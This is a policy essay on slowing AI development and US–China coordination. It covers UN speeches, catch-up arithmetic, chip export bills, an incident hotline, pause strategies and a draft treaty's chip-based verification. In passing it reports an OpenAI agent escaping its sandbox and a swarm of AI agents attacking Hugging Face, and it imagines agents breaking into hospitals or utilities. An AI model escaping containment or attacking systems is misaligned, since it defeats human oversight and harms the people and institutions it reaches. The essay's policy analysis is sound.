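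Altman and Amodei had already taken their case to the UN Security Council on 23 September, at a session where executives from three leading AI companies spoke, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). They warned that rapid progress could concentrate power, help people make biological weapons and erode human control. Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026) summarises their requests as restraint, shared testing standards and strict oversight. An OpenAI agent had escaped its sandbox three days before Altman spoke, and the company told the public two days after his speech. The delay shows why Burnham wants incidents reported quickly.

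Unlike the G20, the Security Council can impose legal duties on every country. It did so in 2004, when it ordered all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. But the US, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution. Trump's position was that the US "rejects" a global approach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), so a binding resolution on AI had almost no chance.

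### Would China overtake?

Opponents of a national slowdown argue that China would keep going and take the lead. Amodei agrees about the stakes, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and disagrees only about how much room the US has to slow down.

A simple calculation gives a rough idea. Suppose the US leads by nine months, in the middle of Amodei's range of six to twelve, and both countries' speeds stay constant. Then:

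**time until China catches up = lead ÷ (China's speed − US speed)**

If the US slowed to half of today's pace and China continued at today's full pace, China would catch up in 9 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 18 months.

| US speed | China at full speed | China at three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 18 months | 3 years |
| Zero (a complete pause) | 9 months | 1 year |

If American labs worked at half speed, slowing China by a quarter would double the time before it caught up. This is why export controls are so important to Amodei's case. They could let American labs spend a year or two on safety and still keep some of their lead. The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because Chinese companies would also have less to copy if the US slowed down.

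The gap in computing power is also wider than the gap in months. Parrack's estimate, that the US has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, leaves room even for a strict limit. Take the research cap that Larsen and Dean illustrate, which cuts a lab's share for capabilities research from 64% to 19%. If China's total is 1 unit and the US total is 9, and the largest American lab has a quarter of the American total, that lab would have about 0.43 units for such research under the cap. A Chinese lab with half of China's total and no cap would have 0.32. (The two labs' shares are invented.)

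Yet factors other than computing power must also matter, because a ninefold advantage has produced a lead of only six to twelve months. Good methods spread quickly through papers, departing staff and released models, which has helped China stay close with far fewer chips. The advantage in chips may soon matter more as AI takes over research, because a country with nine times the chips can run about nine times as many automated researchers of the same quality.

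### Three bills on chips

Amodei backs three bills to protect the American lead, which Mowshowitz lists under the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Each bill deals with a different way for China to get computing power:

- The MATCH Act concerns the machines that make chips. It would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on selling and servicing this equipment in China, and extend American rules to their companies if they did not.
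- The AI OVERWATCH Act concerns chips that China buys openly. It would let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China and other rival countries, much as it can with major arms sales.
- The Chip Security Act concerns smuggling. Advanced chips for export would need a way to confirm their location, and sellers would have to report chips that turned up in the wrong place.

The second bill would limit Trump's discretion. In December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. A company that profits from such sales can lobby a president more easily than both chambers of Congress. Mowshowitz supports all three bills based on what he knows of them, but says he has not read them in full.

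The bills would affect China at different speeds. Blocking a chip sale matters within months, while restrictions on manufacturing equipment mostly affect how many chips China can make years from now. None of the three bills would remove chips that China already has. A Chinese company could also rent computing power in a third country, where the chip stays in its approved location and passes the check.

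There is some tension between trying to hold China back and asking it to cooperate. Chinese leaders could reasonably suspect that an American proposal to slow down was another attempt to keep China behind. But the US and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War and still reached arms control agreements with it. The US could also relax some export controls in return for inspections. Amodei would keep export controls separate from safety negotiations, and wants the US to "hold the line" on chips while it negotiates.

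### The hotline

In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei applauds the White House for setting up an incident reporting hotline with China and encouraging further cooperation. The White House announced these steps in September, when Trump hosted the Chinese president on a state visit.

The July attack on Hugging Face suggests how such a line could be useful. If a swarm of American AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital or power company, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the US government. In a quick call, US officials could explain what had happened, give technical details that would help to stop the agents, and prevent retaliation. In 1971 the US and the Soviet Union agreed, for much the same reason, to notify each other at once of certain nuclear accidents.

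A hotline works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, who declined. The government also has to know about an incident before it can report it. OpenAI took twelve days to discover the July swarm, so China could have been the first to tell American officials about an attack.

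The hotline shows that Beijing is willing to talk about accidents, but not that it would agree to slow down. China's earlier statements are also ambiguous. In 2024 Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2025 China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, but it has stressed development and equal access to the technology at least as much as safety. Chinese leaders might welcome a role in writing global rules and still reject any that would keep their country in second place.

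### Pause first, or pace

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think Amodei has the order wrong. Since they expect the slowdown to need many years, far longer than the American lead, they think a deal with China is probably necessary. They would proceed in three stages:

1. The US pauses AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious.
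2. It tries very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.
3. If the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race to superintelligence, the US resumes as slowly as it can without losing, while looking for ways to slow China.

The formula above supports their point about the lead. For a nine-month lead to last five years, China's speed could exceed that of the US by no more than 15% of today's pace (9 ÷ 60). If the US slowed to a quarter of its present speed, China would have to slow to 40%. Export controls might account for some of that slowdown, but relying on them for all of it would be reckless.

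Amodei calls stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states would continue, which Lifland's second stage is meant to prevent. Their positions differ because they disagree about how long it will take to learn to build superintelligence safely. In September Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that a lead protected by export controls could provide nearly that much time. Lifland thinks the work will take much longer, so no American lead could provide enough time.

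Amodei and Lifland are closer on what to do if the pessimists are right. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Lifland thinks it may be possible but will take many years. Amodei has not explained what he would do in that case, which is the most important one here. If Anthropic said what evidence would persuade it that a year or two was not enough, outsiders could at least tell when, by its own argument, an international deal was needed.

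Lifland also assumes that a pause would make China more willing to negotiate. Past pauses in nuclear testing had mixed results. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the US would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained, and within two months the US, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such tests. In 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the US to join him. The US went on testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987.

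Kennedy's gesture followed years of negotiation, and he gave up little because each side already had a large arsenal. The US would give up more by pausing AI development. If China continued at full speed, a six-month pause would cut a nine-month American lead to three months. The first big US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms took about two and a half years to negotiate. American officials would therefore need to know early whether China was serious, so the best time for preliminary talks is before a pause begins. The US could start them while Congress is still debating Amodei's law.

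### How countries could check on each other

Neither country would trust the other's word that it had slowed down. Lifland names as one possible model a detailed draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the US and China that would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using existing AI.

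The draft relies mainly on chips, because a handful of companies make the advanced ones and nobody can train a large model without them. Checking would work roughly as follows:

1. Each country declares its AI chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, has to be in a declared facility.
2. Inspectors monitor the factories that make advanced chips and follow new ones to their destinations.
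3. Inside the facilities, they check what the chips are doing. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires monitoring of those above 10²².
4. Intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites help to find anything that a country has not declared.

The ban starts at 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, so it would cover any new frontier model. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and typically achieves perhaps 40% of that in training. Sixteen of them would need almost five years to reach the threshold, so the draft can leave such small groups of chips alone.

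However, a thousand H100s could reach the limit in a month while using only about as much electricity as a thousand homes, so satellites would not pick them out. If the two countries had five million such chips between them and inspectors lost track of 0.1%, the missing chips would be enough for five illegal clusters of this size. But a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would be small by today's standards. Using 10²⁶ operations in a month would take nearly 100,000 H100s and as much power as a small city, which would be very hard to hide. The low limit therefore leaves a margin for undetected cheating.

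That margin shrinks as researchers learn to do more with the same hardware. If the computing power needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year, a cheat could achieve with 10²⁴ operations what had taken nine times as many two years earlier. The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect. This ban is its weakest part, because researchers can develop ideas without a data centre. Inspectors could interview leading researchers and protect whistleblowers, but a determined government could keep a small team's work secret for years.

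Monitoring what chips do would require companies to let foreign inspectors near computers that hold customers' data and trade secrets. Pretraining is recognisable because thousands of chips constantly exchange large amounts of data. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from serving customers, since much of it consists of running the model and scoring the results. Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips, but this would also slow some legitimate work.

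These difficulties are a reason to prefer simple rules. Inspectors who know where the chips are can check a ban on large training runs fairly well. To check Amodei's waiting period in another country, they would have to know which model was helping with which research project, which would require access similar to METR's at Anthropic. China and the US are equally unlikely to give each other such access. A slowdown that works inside the US through embedded evaluators may therefore need a cruder limit, such as a cap on training, to work internationally.

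Scher and colleagues thought their agreement would have been technically sufficient if countries had adopted it in November 2025, but acknowledged that the political will did not exist and that better AI methods could weaken the agreement. A year of fast progress has since made the proposed limits less protective. Some of the groundwork would be useful even without a treaty, such as the location checks in the Chip Security Act, which Amodei supports as a way to stop smuggling. The same checks would help inspectors find chips under an agreement with China. Each year without them adds to the number of chips whose location nobody can confirm.
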